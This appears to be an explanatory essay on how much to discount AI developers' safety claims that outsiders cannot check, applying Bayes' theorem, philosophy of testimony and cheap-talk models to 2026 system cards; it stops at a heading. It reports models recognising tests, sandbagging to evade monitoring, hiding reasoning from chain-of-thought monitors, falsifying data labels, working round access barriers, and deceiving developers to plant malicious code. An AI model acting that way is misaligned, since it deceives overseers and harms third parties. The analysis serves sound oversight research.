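# How much to discount AI developers' safety claims that cannot be checked

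## Safety claims that outsiders cannot check

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish statements about which dangers they tested a model for, what the tests found, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. These are *self-reports*, statements about a product's safety made by the company that builds or sells it. A self-report that a model is safe, or that a test found no serious problem, is an *all-clear*. Customers, investors and governments rely on self-reports because the developers hold most of the evidence and usually run the tests. Often nobody outside the company can confirm or refute these statements, and the company gains if people believe them.

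In 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. In *Path to Astra*, a 1 September announcement about a model it was preparing to release, OpenAI wrote that, judging by "retrospective testing", the safeguards in its public products at the time of the incident would have prevented it. The announcement does not describe that testing. To check the claim, a reader would need the records of what the agents did, a copy of the safeguards as they were at the time, and the result of every test run, including any in which the safeguards failed.

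Two days later OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (acting against what its developers or users intend) as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. To check this, a reader would need the tasks, the rules for raising a flag, and an estimate of how much misbehaviour goes unflagged. The estimate matters because the same overview reported that Astra controls its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, better than Sol does, and puts less incriminating material into it. If the flagging system reads that reasoning, as OpenAI's deployed monitors do, some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

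Anthropic's June 2026 launch page, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, introduced a model "made safe for general use". A reader would have to find out what "safe" rules out before looking for evidence.

### The documents and the tests

Developers publish most of these claims in a *system card*, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that each cover all its models.

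The system card follows a *safety framework*, the developer's published rules for which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2026) calls its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary, and the company reissued it three times between late April and early July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for hacking if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a stated goal.

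A *pre-release test*, or evaluation, measures whether a model comes near such a line. Some tests set a threshold. On two tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then grade what they get. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it zero out of four. Other tests tempt a model to misbehave. OpenAI placed tempting targets beside very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack those targets instead of doing its work. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Outside testers contribute to some of these tests, but Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house.

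### Secret evidence, vague wording, missing methods

Outsiders may be unable to check a safety claim because the company keeps the evidence secret, because the claim is too vague for any evidence to count against it, or because nobody has a method that would settle it. Giving outsiders more access solves the first problem but not the second.

Secrecy is the most familiar obstacle to checking developers' safety claims. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. Outsiders also lack access to some models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, notes that the company's most capable model in mid-July was "Model 2", which it used only internally.

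In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. But they object that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose that independent auditors see the private material, and they grade audits on four levels by how little the auditor has to take on trust from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

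Some outsiders already have partial access to developers' private information. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also had extensive non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By mid-September 2026, before either review appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had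 promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. The public still cannot see the private data and has to rely on the evaluators' reports, though the evaluators have less to gain than the developer.

Vagueness is harder to fix. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. She thinks outsiders first need concrete evidence of what each company does about the risk, in enough detail for a competitor to copy it and for outside scientists to judge whether it works. She wants investigators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions so that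 readers can form their own view.

Anthropic's ratings support her point. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rated alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in a changelog entry of 25 June. Outsiders could not have told from the evidence which rating was the mistake. In August the company raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, quoted Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating. Unless a company attaches a probability to "very low", or names events that would count against it, the rating is compatible with almost any outcome short of a catastrophe.

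The same problem affects thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card, calls Anthropic's risk assessments ultimately "a function of vibes" and asks what higher score would have triggered the stricter biological category, though he adds that most of the decisions come out well. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Google DeepMind, among others, to make its thresholds measurable. A number at least gives outsiders something specific to dispute. One reason Anthropic gave for placing Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research was that it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that was attributable to AI. By Mowshowitz's account, METR later estimated the speed-up inside the company at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, and he could say exactly why he thought Anthropic had put the threshold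 in the wrong place.

Other claims would be hard to test even if the company opened every file. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, explain why with an analogy from ordinary software. Each yes-or-no branch in a program can double the number of routes through it. Fifty branches in a row can give 2<sup>50</sup> routes, about 1.1 quadrillion, and a machine trying a million of them every second would need about 36 years. Testers therefore try a sample and infer the rest, but the inference depends on an assumption about where the errors lie, which they do not know. Language models are even harder to test because they accept any text as input.

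If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in a million uses therefore takes roughly three million clean trials, and the result covers only uses that resemble the trials. Ordinary use does not resemble the trials if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Cotra argues that alignment benchmarks have a related problem, because it is hard to tell whether training made a model better behaved or taught it to do well on the benchmark.

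Her argument is strongest for loss of control, the risk she is writing about, and weaker for misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), against 59% for Sol. These figures are specific enough to be proved wrong, since an auditor with the prompts and the model could rerun the test. The verification that Brundage and colleagues propose makes sense now for claims like this.

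### Who gains from belief

A developer has several reasons to want people to believe it when it says a model is safe. It wants to sell the model, and Anthropic's page announcing one "made safe for general use" also lists the price, $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens. It also wants to attract investors. In mid-September 2026 the news site Axios reported that Anthropic was about to file for a share offering that could raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Legislators who feel reassured have less reason to regulate. A reputation for care also helps a developer hire, because many researchers in the field think the technology could be catastrophic.

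The people who check and criticise the developers also have interests at stake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* notes that AI companies have in many cases paid their reviewers for testing services, and have hired away the reviewers' staff with better pay and equity. Cotra works at METR, which would have more work if her advice were followed. That is no reason to think she is wrong, but readers hold the same kind of interest against the companies.

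*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), an Axios article, reports that critics immediately attacked the idea of a pause in AI development after four leading American developers endorsed the possibility following a series of hacking incidents. The critics found it odd that a company would warn of catastrophe while preparing a record share sale. They also objected that evaluators employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the models, and they singled out the financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR. White House adviser David Sacks spoke of "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, and a pause could freeze their lead in place. The investor Gavin Baker thought that Anthropic's chief executive was surely sincere and that his proposals were also good for his business.

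Several of these critics have financial or policy interests at stake. Technology executives who favour cheaper "open" models, which anyone can download and modify, stand to lose if new rules restrict those models. The article is also a reporter's account of a quarrel among insiders, which is not enough to support its headline that "no one trusts AI companies". Much of the distrust it describes concerned companies' warnings of danger, which raise separate problems.

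### Believing what one cannot check

Philosophers call learning something from another person's word *testimony*, and they have long disagreed about whether it deserves trust by default. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that it does. He thought people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that experience then teaches them when to withhold belief. A child who waited for proof that its parents were reliable would never learn to talk. David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that a report deserves belief only so far as experience shows that reports of its kind match the facts. He counted a witness's interest in the matter among the grounds for suspicion. The usual objection to Hume is that no one person has checked enough reports to justify the trust that everyone places in testimony.

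The disagreement between Reid and Hume matters less for AI companies than it might seem. A follower of Reid can treat a trillion-dollar interest as a reason to withhold trust, and a follower of Hume can believe a developer whose past claims held up. They disagree about a new company with no record, and about whether a reader may presume that nothing important is missing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Reid would accept that presumption until there was a reason to doubt it, while Hume would ask how often companies in that position had left the worst out.

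In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who cannot follow the technical arguments can judge between experts. He suggested looking at how the experts argue against one another, how many other experts agree, and each expert's credentials, interests and biases, and track record. He warned that agreement adds little when one expert merely relies on another, and the same caution applies to any review based solely on the developer's own report. He thought track record was the most promising guide because novices may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, people who cannot calculate when an eclipse will occur can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

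These considerations give a reader reason to believe a developer somewhat less than she would believe someone else. The *discount* is how much less a claim moves her belief than the same claim would if it came from a competent source with no stake. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that a safeguard stops nearly all attempts at misuse. If a capable laboratory with nothing to gain reported that it does, she would move to 90%. If the developer reported the same thing, she would move to 65%, so her discount is 25 percentage points. The likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the developer is to make the claim if it is true and if it is false, measures this more exactly. At a full discount, the claim would give her no information, so she would stay at 50% and not go lower.

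Discounting a developer's safety claim does not mean accusing the developer of lying. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons misuse had not covered contractors' conversations with its models, about 133 million exchanges. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its previous, more favourable rating of that risk after the fact. A company in that position could have published the earlier rating in good faith and still misled everyone who took it at face value.

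## How a company's word should change a belief

A reader who has some opinion of a speaker can calculate how far the speaker's word should move her. The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest when stated in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.70 means odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33. On hearing a claim, the reader multiplies:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

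The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false. To convert odds back into a probability, the reader divides the odds by one plus the odds.

Suppose a reader thinks a new AI model is 70% likely to be safe, and a disinterested tester examines it and says it is safe. The tester says this of 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, so hearing it should multiply her odds by 9.5. They rise from 2.33 to about 22, which is a probability of 96%. Suppose instead that she hears the claim from the company that built the model, which says it of 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. Her odds should then rise by a factor of only about 1.6, to a probability of 79%. The company's claim raises her probability by 9 percentage points instead of the tester's 26, so her discount is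 17 points.

Both speakers are equally likely to call a safe model safe, so the entire discount comes from how differently they would describe a dangerous one. A company therefore cannot prove it is credible by pointing out that most of its assurances were correct. In this example, 79% of the company's assurances are correct, but 70% of the models were safe to begin with.

### A speaker who may not be honest

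Readers will rarely know how often a company would call a dangerous model safe, but they may have a view on how likely it is to report what its test found. Let *h* be that probability, and suppose that a company that does not report faithfully says "safe" whatever the result. A safe model passes the test with probability *t*, and an unsafe one with probability *f*.

If the model is safe, she will hear an all-clear with probability (1 − *h*) + *ht*. If it is unsafe, she will hear one with probability (1 − *h*) + *hf*. So:

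likelihood ratio = (1 − *h* + *ht*) / (1 − *h* + *hf*)

The top line is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. The bottom line cannot fall below 1 − *h*, because a company that says "safe" regardless will also say it about dangerous models. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − *h*), and it reaches that limit only if the test is perfect.

If *h* is 0.5 and the company's test is as accurate as the disinterested tester's, the ratio is 0.975/0.55, or about 1.8, and the reader's belief rises from 0.70 to 0.81. With a perfect test, the ratio would be 2 and her belief would reach 0.82.

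| Chance of a faithful report (*h*) | Ratio with the tester's accuracy | Limit with a perfect test | Belief after the all-clear, from 0.70 (tester's accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 5 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 8.7 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 9.5 | none | 0.96 |

The company in the running example, with its ratio of 1.6, has an *h* a little above 0.4. Such a company gains almost nothing from more thorough testing until it gives people reason to think it would have published a bad result. The limit also makes high confidence hard to reach. To raise her belief from 0.70 to 0.99 on a company's word alone, a reader needs a ratio of at least 42, so she must be nearly 98% sure of a faithful report even if the test never errs.

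The assumption that an unfaithful company always says "safe" is harsh, because some companies might exaggerate a middling result but still admit a terrible one. If an unfaithful company says "safe" with probability *a*, the limit becomes 1 + *h*/((1 − *h*)*a*). With *h* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.8, the limit is 2.25 instead of 2, so relaxing the assumption a little does not change it much.

An all-clear also affects the reader's estimate of the company's honesty. Before hearing it, she expected a faithful company to say "safe" with probability 0.695 (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10) and an unfaithful one to say it with probability 1. Because an unfaithful company was more likely to give the all-clear, her estimate of *h* falls from 0.50 to about 0.41, even though she is now more confident that the model is safe. If she later learns that the model was safe, her estimate of *h* recovers to 0.49, but no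 higher than it began, since an unfaithful company would have said the same thing. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the estimate drops to 0.09.

At *h* = 0 the ratio is 1 and her belief stays at 0.70. It would fall below that only if the company were more likely to say "safe" about dangerous models than about safe ones. That could happen if, for instance, a company reassured the public only about products that worried it, but a reader would need evidence of such a habit. A general motive to reassure people is not enough, because the company has it whether the model is safe or not.

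### Judging the source by the message

The arithmetic needs a value for *h*. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes two ways of estimating how reliable a source is. One is to compare its past reports with what happened, as people do with pregnancy tests, where the truth comes out within months. For AI companies, that means looking at their record of keeping safety promises. The other is to ask whether the source's claims fit what one already believes. If a distant acquaintance says that vaccines cause autism, most people trust the acquaintance less, without investigating vaccines.

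Philosophers' formal schemes for this second method differ in how they model an unreliable source. In *Testimony* and other chapters of *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) model a source as either perfectly reliable or no better than a random device, which says "yes" with probability *a* whatever the truth. The honesty calculation above, with a perfect test, is the special case in which *a* is 1. The usual choice for *a* is 0.5. If *h* is also 0.5, an all-clear has a ratio of 3 instead of 2, and the reader's trust in the company rises from 0.50 to 0.58 instead of falling.

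In this scheme, trust rises whenever the reader thought the claim more probable beforehand than *a*. If unreliable sources answer by tossing a coin, then agreeing with an informed reader is a mild sign of competence. But for a company with a model to sell, *a* is close to 1, so the company should earn no trust by telling people what they already thought.

Erik Olsson's scheme, which Merdes and colleagues compare with the one above, allows any degree of reliability, from a source that is always right to one that is always wrong. Two readers might start with the same spread of opinion about a company's reliability, averaging a two-thirds chance that it is right on any given question. One thinks it 70% likely that the company's model is safe, and the other thinks it 30% likely. If the company then says the model is safe, the first reader's average estimate of its reliability rises to 0.71 and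 the second's falls to 0.62. Neither has learned anything about the company's conduct, and their estimates change only because the claim fits or conflicts with what they already thought likely.

An older approach, from David Schum and Judea Pearl, keeps the evidence separate from the report of it and holds the reporter's reliability fixed. This avoids this problem, but the reader has to get the reliability from another source.

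People do seem to judge sources by their messages. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) studied how each influences the other, and an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's scheme as a description of how people revise their trust. Whether they should revise it this way is a separate question. Merdes and colleagues ran simulations in which a reader received ten reports from one source, with a thousand runs for each combination of settings. Readers who revised their trust as they went along ended up with about as accurate a set of beliefs as a reader who kept her trust fixed at 0.66. When they started from mild trust, they also failed to notice that a source was systematically wrong unless they already knew how often claims of that kind were true, and even then they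 often missed it.

Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither scheme solves the problem when there is no record of past success. An earlier simulation study, *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018), found conditions in which no strategy helps.

The method works for vaccines because most people have good independent grounds for their view, but hardly anyone has such grounds for a view about a newly released AI model. So a reader should base *h* on the company's record and incentives, and give little weight to whether its claim that the model is safe seems plausible.

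Reasonable people will still choose different values of *h*. A reader who sets *h* at 0.9 goes from 0.70 to 0.92 on hearing the all-clear, while one who sets it at 0.1 goes only to 0.72, and both have reasoned correctly. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by Henderson and Gebharter, shows that differing views of a source's reliability can be enough to polarise people, even when their prior opinions on the question don't affect how they treat the evidence. Some of the disagreement over AI companies' safety claims may arise this way, and if so, more claims from the same companies will not settle it.

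### Ten all-clears from one company

A company might publish ten favourable test results for a model. With *h* at 0.5, one all-clear has a ratio of about 1.8. If the ten results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give a combined ratio of about 300 and a belief of 0.999.

The multiplication would be correct for ten separate speakers, each with its own independent chance of being honest and its own independent test. It is wrong for one company. If the company is the kind that says "safe" regardless, it will do so all ten times. If it reports faithfully, all ten results count. For ten tests whose errors are independent, the ratio is:

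(1 − *h* + *ht*<sup>10</sup>) / (1 − *h* + *hf*<sup>10</sup>)

With the same numbers as before, the ratio for ten reported passes is about 1.6, less than the 1.8 for a single all-clear, and the reader's probability that the model is safe ends at 0.79. Even a safe model fails one test in twenty, so an honest company with a safe model would report at least one failure in ten tests about 40% of the time. A perfect run therefore lowers the reader's probability that the company is honest to 0.30. If the company instead repeats a single result in its system card, launch post and interviews, the repetitions add no evidence and the ratio stays at 1.8.

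The calculation assumes that a company is either honest about all its results or about none of them, but real companies are more mixed. If different teams report different tests, and some teams are more candid than others, ten results are stronger evidence than the calculation shows. They would count as ten independent results only if each team's candour were unrelated to the others', which is unlikely when the teams work for the same management and publish in the same document.

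Merdes and colleagues identify the mistake of taking the claims one at a time, carrying forward a new belief and a new level of trust after each. A reader who does this ignores that the first claim has linked the two, because if the company was lying then, it is probably lying now. She gives later claims the wrong weight, and her final opinion can depend on the order in which they arrived. The correct method is to consider all the claims at once, starting from her original *h*. Her starting opinion of the company then always limits how much its claims can change her belief, since the ratio stays below 1/(1 − *h*) however many all-clears it issues.

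Independent sources do not have this problem. Bovens and Hartmann examine a kind of reasoning they call "too odd not to be true". By this reasoning, several independent witnesses who give the same implausible report deserve more confidence than if the report had been plausible, because they would be unlikely to hit on the same strange story if they were wrong. The reasoning fails if they got the story from one another.

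### Honest reports of weak tests

A company can report its test result faithfully and still mislead if dangerous models can pass the test. For example, a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them will pass whether or not it is safe.

Suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test with probability *q* and then always behaves safely. Its chance of passing rises from 0.10 to *q* + 0.10(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.5, the chance is 0.55, and the ratio for a perfectly honest report drops from 9.5 to 1.7, about the same as for a good test reported by a company with an *h* of 0.5. The limit also has a similar form, since the ratio can never exceed 1/*q*. The two faults compound, so with *h* and *q* both at 0.5, the ratio is about 1.3 and the reader's belief rises only from 0.70 to 0.75.

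Doubts about *h* and doubts about *q* call for different remedies, though. A disinterested tester who ran the same test would also reach only 1.7. By the definition used here, an honest company's claim therefore deserves no discount, because nobody else's word would be better evidence. Bringing in outsiders addresses doubts about *h* but does not change *q*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days with a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning effort Apollo allowed, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" in either direction. An all-clear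 from Apollo would therefore have been weak evidence, even though Apollo had much less to gain from a favourable result than OpenAI did.

Those percentages are not estimates of *q*, because a model may mention a test and then behave exactly as it would have anyway. It may also recognise a test without writing that down, and Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does.

Developers try to lower *q* by making tests resemble ordinary work. In the simulation of internal coding tasks where Astra drew half as many serious flags as Sol, OpenAI replayed real conversations up to their last turn and had each model continue them. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags.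 Written awareness of a test therefore does not explain the improvement, though unwritten awareness might. The counts are also small, at 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks.

The trend is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported the next version of Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and performed about the same on most alignment tests. He takes the level scores to mean that developers are losing ground. The arithmetic partly supports him, because the same score carries a lower ratio if *q* rises from one model to the next.

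### OpenAI's claim of 0%

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built the test that places tempting targets beside very hard hacking tasks, and the page cites the results as part of its evidence. The page reports that Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%.

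The test adapts ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where it was off limits but easier to reach. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. The system card gives Sol's rate of attack as 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort, which is higher than the rate on the launch page.

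How much the result should change a reader's belief depends on which claim she is judging. It gives no evidence of how OpenAI's models compare with other developers' models, because OpenAI lists scores on this test only for its own two models. OpenAI did run competitors' models on another in-house test, of safety in computer use, where the misbehaviour rate was 2.4% for Astra and 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

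The narrowest claim is that Astra takes this kind of bait far less often than Sol. The test measures exactly that, and chance cannot explain the gap. OpenAI mentions another behaviour that appeared in 0.2% of Astra's cases on the test, which implies at least 400 runs. The remaining doubt is whether OpenAI reported the result faithfully, so the ratio is close to its limit of 1/(1 − *h*). A fairly high *h* seems reasonable because the figure is specific, any insider with the logs could contradict it, and the same document reports results unflattering to OpenAI. If *h* is 0.9, the ratio is about 10, which would raise a reader's probability for the claim from 0.70 to 0.96.

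Most readers care about the broader question of whether Astra stays within its authority when it does real work. The test is weak evidence on that question because it covers two planted services in unusually hard hacking problems. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in the system card, cautioning that a rate of zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". The launch page omits this caution where it presents the figures.

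Other tests in the same system card gave less flattering results. In simulated office work, when Astra met a barrier such as an access-denied error, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in some of these it invented identities to deceive software developers and tried to get malicious code into their projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra went outside its task in 2 of 500 runs.

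The institute's results are open to the same doubt as OpenAI's, except that they may overstate the danger. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it is right about that, the 60 runs are weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping.

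Astra may have scored zero because it learned to respect boundaries, or because it learned to leave obvious bait alone. OpenAI states that it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions throughout training but built no training exercises to imitate this test. That favours the first explanation, though readers have to take the statement on trust too. Sol reasoned about how the bait was constructed and frequently attacked it anyway, which also suggests that recognising the trap isn't enough to produce a zero. However, Astra did reason about how OpenAI would grade it, mostly about whether the task was impossible by design. OpenAI writes that tests on which models voice such reasoning "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals", meaning tests that a model saw during training.

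A rough calculation shows that the weakness lies more in the test than in doubts about OpenAI's honesty. Suppose that a model which oversteps elsewhere would still score zero on this test half the time. A much lower figure is hard to defend now that Astra has scored zero here and 12% in the institute's simulations. If OpenAI's report is certainly faithful, the ratio is 1.9 and the reader's belief rises from 0.70 to 0.82. If *h* is 0.9, it rises to 0.80. Removing every doubt about OpenAI's honesty would therefore raise her belief by less than two percentage points, and taking the institute's results into account would probably lower it by more than that.

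## Why assurances alone say little, and what penalties for falsehood add

How much weight an all-clear deserves depends heavily on *h*, the chance that the company reports its test results faithfully. Economists work out that chance from what the speaker could gain or lose by making a statement. They start from *cheap talk*, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making, even if they are false.

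### What free statements can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a speaker who knows the truth can convey to a listener who wants something slightly different. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both.

In the standard example, the truth *t* is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose *t* is how safe an AI model is, from 0 for extremely dangerous to 1 for extremely safe, and the action *a* is how freely a regulator allows people to use it. The regulator wants *a* to equal *t*, and her loss is (*a* − *t*)<sup>2</sup>. The company wants people to be able to use the model a little more freely, with *a* equal to *t* + *b*, so its loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>. The gap *b* measures how far apart their interests are.

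Suppose *b* is 1/20 and the regulator believes any number she hears. A company with a model at 0.50 would say 0.55, because that would get it exactly the freedom it wants. Other companies would exaggerate too, so the regulator would learn to subtract something, and the companies would then add more. Exact numbers therefore can't be credible. But a company can still credibly say which of a few broad ranges its model falls in, because to exaggerate it would have to move up a whole range, which may give the model more freedom than even the company wants.

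On hearing a range, the regulator acts on its midpoint. A company whose model sits exactly on the line between two ranges must be indifferent between them, because otherwise companies just beside the line would switch. Its ideal action, *t* + *b*, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, goes through the algebra, which comes down to one rule:

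length of a range = length of the range below it + 4*b*

When *b* is 1/20, each range is 1/5 longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length *w*, three ranges have lengths *w*, *w* + 1/5 and *w* + 2/5. These must add up to 1, so *w* is 2/15 and the cut-points are 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth range won't fit, because the extra lengths alone (1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5) add up to more than 1. When *b* is 1/4, a second range would have to be longer than the first by 1, the length of the whole scale, so there is only one range and the company says the same thing whatever it knows.

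| Gap *b* | Most messages possible | Models that get the most favourable message | Likelihood ratio of that message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | top 53% | 3.0 |
| 1/10 | 2 | top 70% | 1.75 |
| 1/5 | 2 | top 90% | 1.2 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | all | 1 |

The last column assumes that a reader counts a model as safe if it is above 0.7.

In this model, good news is vaguer than bad news. When the gap is 1/20, the company's best assurance tells the regulator only that its AI model is in the upper 53%, while its worst message places the AI model in the bottom 13%. When the gap is 1/5, the company admits to a problem only if its AI model is in the bottom tenth. Cheap talk is still useful when the parties have similar interests. At a gap of 1/20, the three possible messages remove about four fifths of the regulator's uncertainty, measured as variance. However, there is always another equilibrium,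 which economists call babbling, in which the company's messages carry no information and the regulator ignores them.

Nobody can measure *b* for an AI company, but its rough size depends on who would suffer if the assurance were wrong. Sobel (2007) points out in *Cheap Talk* that statements about quality with no penalty for falsehood convey no information if every seller wants the same response from the buyer, however good or bad the product is. A company that wanted full freedom for its model even if the model were dangerous would be in that position. AI companies are not quite in that position, because a catastrophe traced to a company's model could ruin the company too. Even without penalties for falsehood, a company's assurances therefore deserve more weight on dangers that would destroy it than on harms that would fall mainly on other people.

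### Why claims stay inflated when lying is costly

Lying usually has some cost, which may come from penalties after an audit, the effort of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) keeps the same speaker and listener but adds a cost that grows with the size of the lie. If a company's model is at *t* and the company claims *m*, the cost is *k*(*m* − *t*)<sup>2</sup>, where *k* sets how steeply the cost rises.

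Suppose the gap is 1/4, at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and *k* is also 1/4. Companies with models below about 0.275 now each make a different claim, so the regulator can work out the truth even though they all exaggerate. A company with a model at 0.10 claims about 0.48, and one at 0.20 claims about 0.71. Every company with a model above 0.275 claims a perfect 1, and the regulator's best estimate for those models is 0.64.

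The regulator knows how much companies inflate their claims, so she corrects for it. This hurts honest companies, because if one truthfully reported that its model was at 0.48, she would take the model for a 0.10.

A higher penalty for lying makes assurances much more informative. If *k* rises from 1/4 to 1, companies reveal how safe their models are up to a level of about 0.66, and models claimed to be at 1 average 0.83. Kartik also shows how much conflict of interest a given penalty can offset. In this example, assurances convey some information as long as *b* is less than *k* + 1/4. But no finite penalty in his model lets claims tell all the companies apart, because each company would have to claim more than the one below it, and those near the top run out of higher claims to make.

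So penalties for falsehood mostly help a reader identify the worst models, which matter most to someone worried about catastrophe. But the strongest safety claim remains weak evidence. A company that calls its model safe without qualification may be very careful or only average, so a reader learns more from a qualified claim.

Kartik cites evidence of the same pattern in finance, where analysts tend to give inflated recommendations on shares that their own firms underwrite. He also notes that people in laboratory experiments often reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts, partly because many of them dislike lying. This gives some reason to think the theory is too pessimistic, although the people in those experiments had less at stake than a company about to sell shares.

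### What the law punishes

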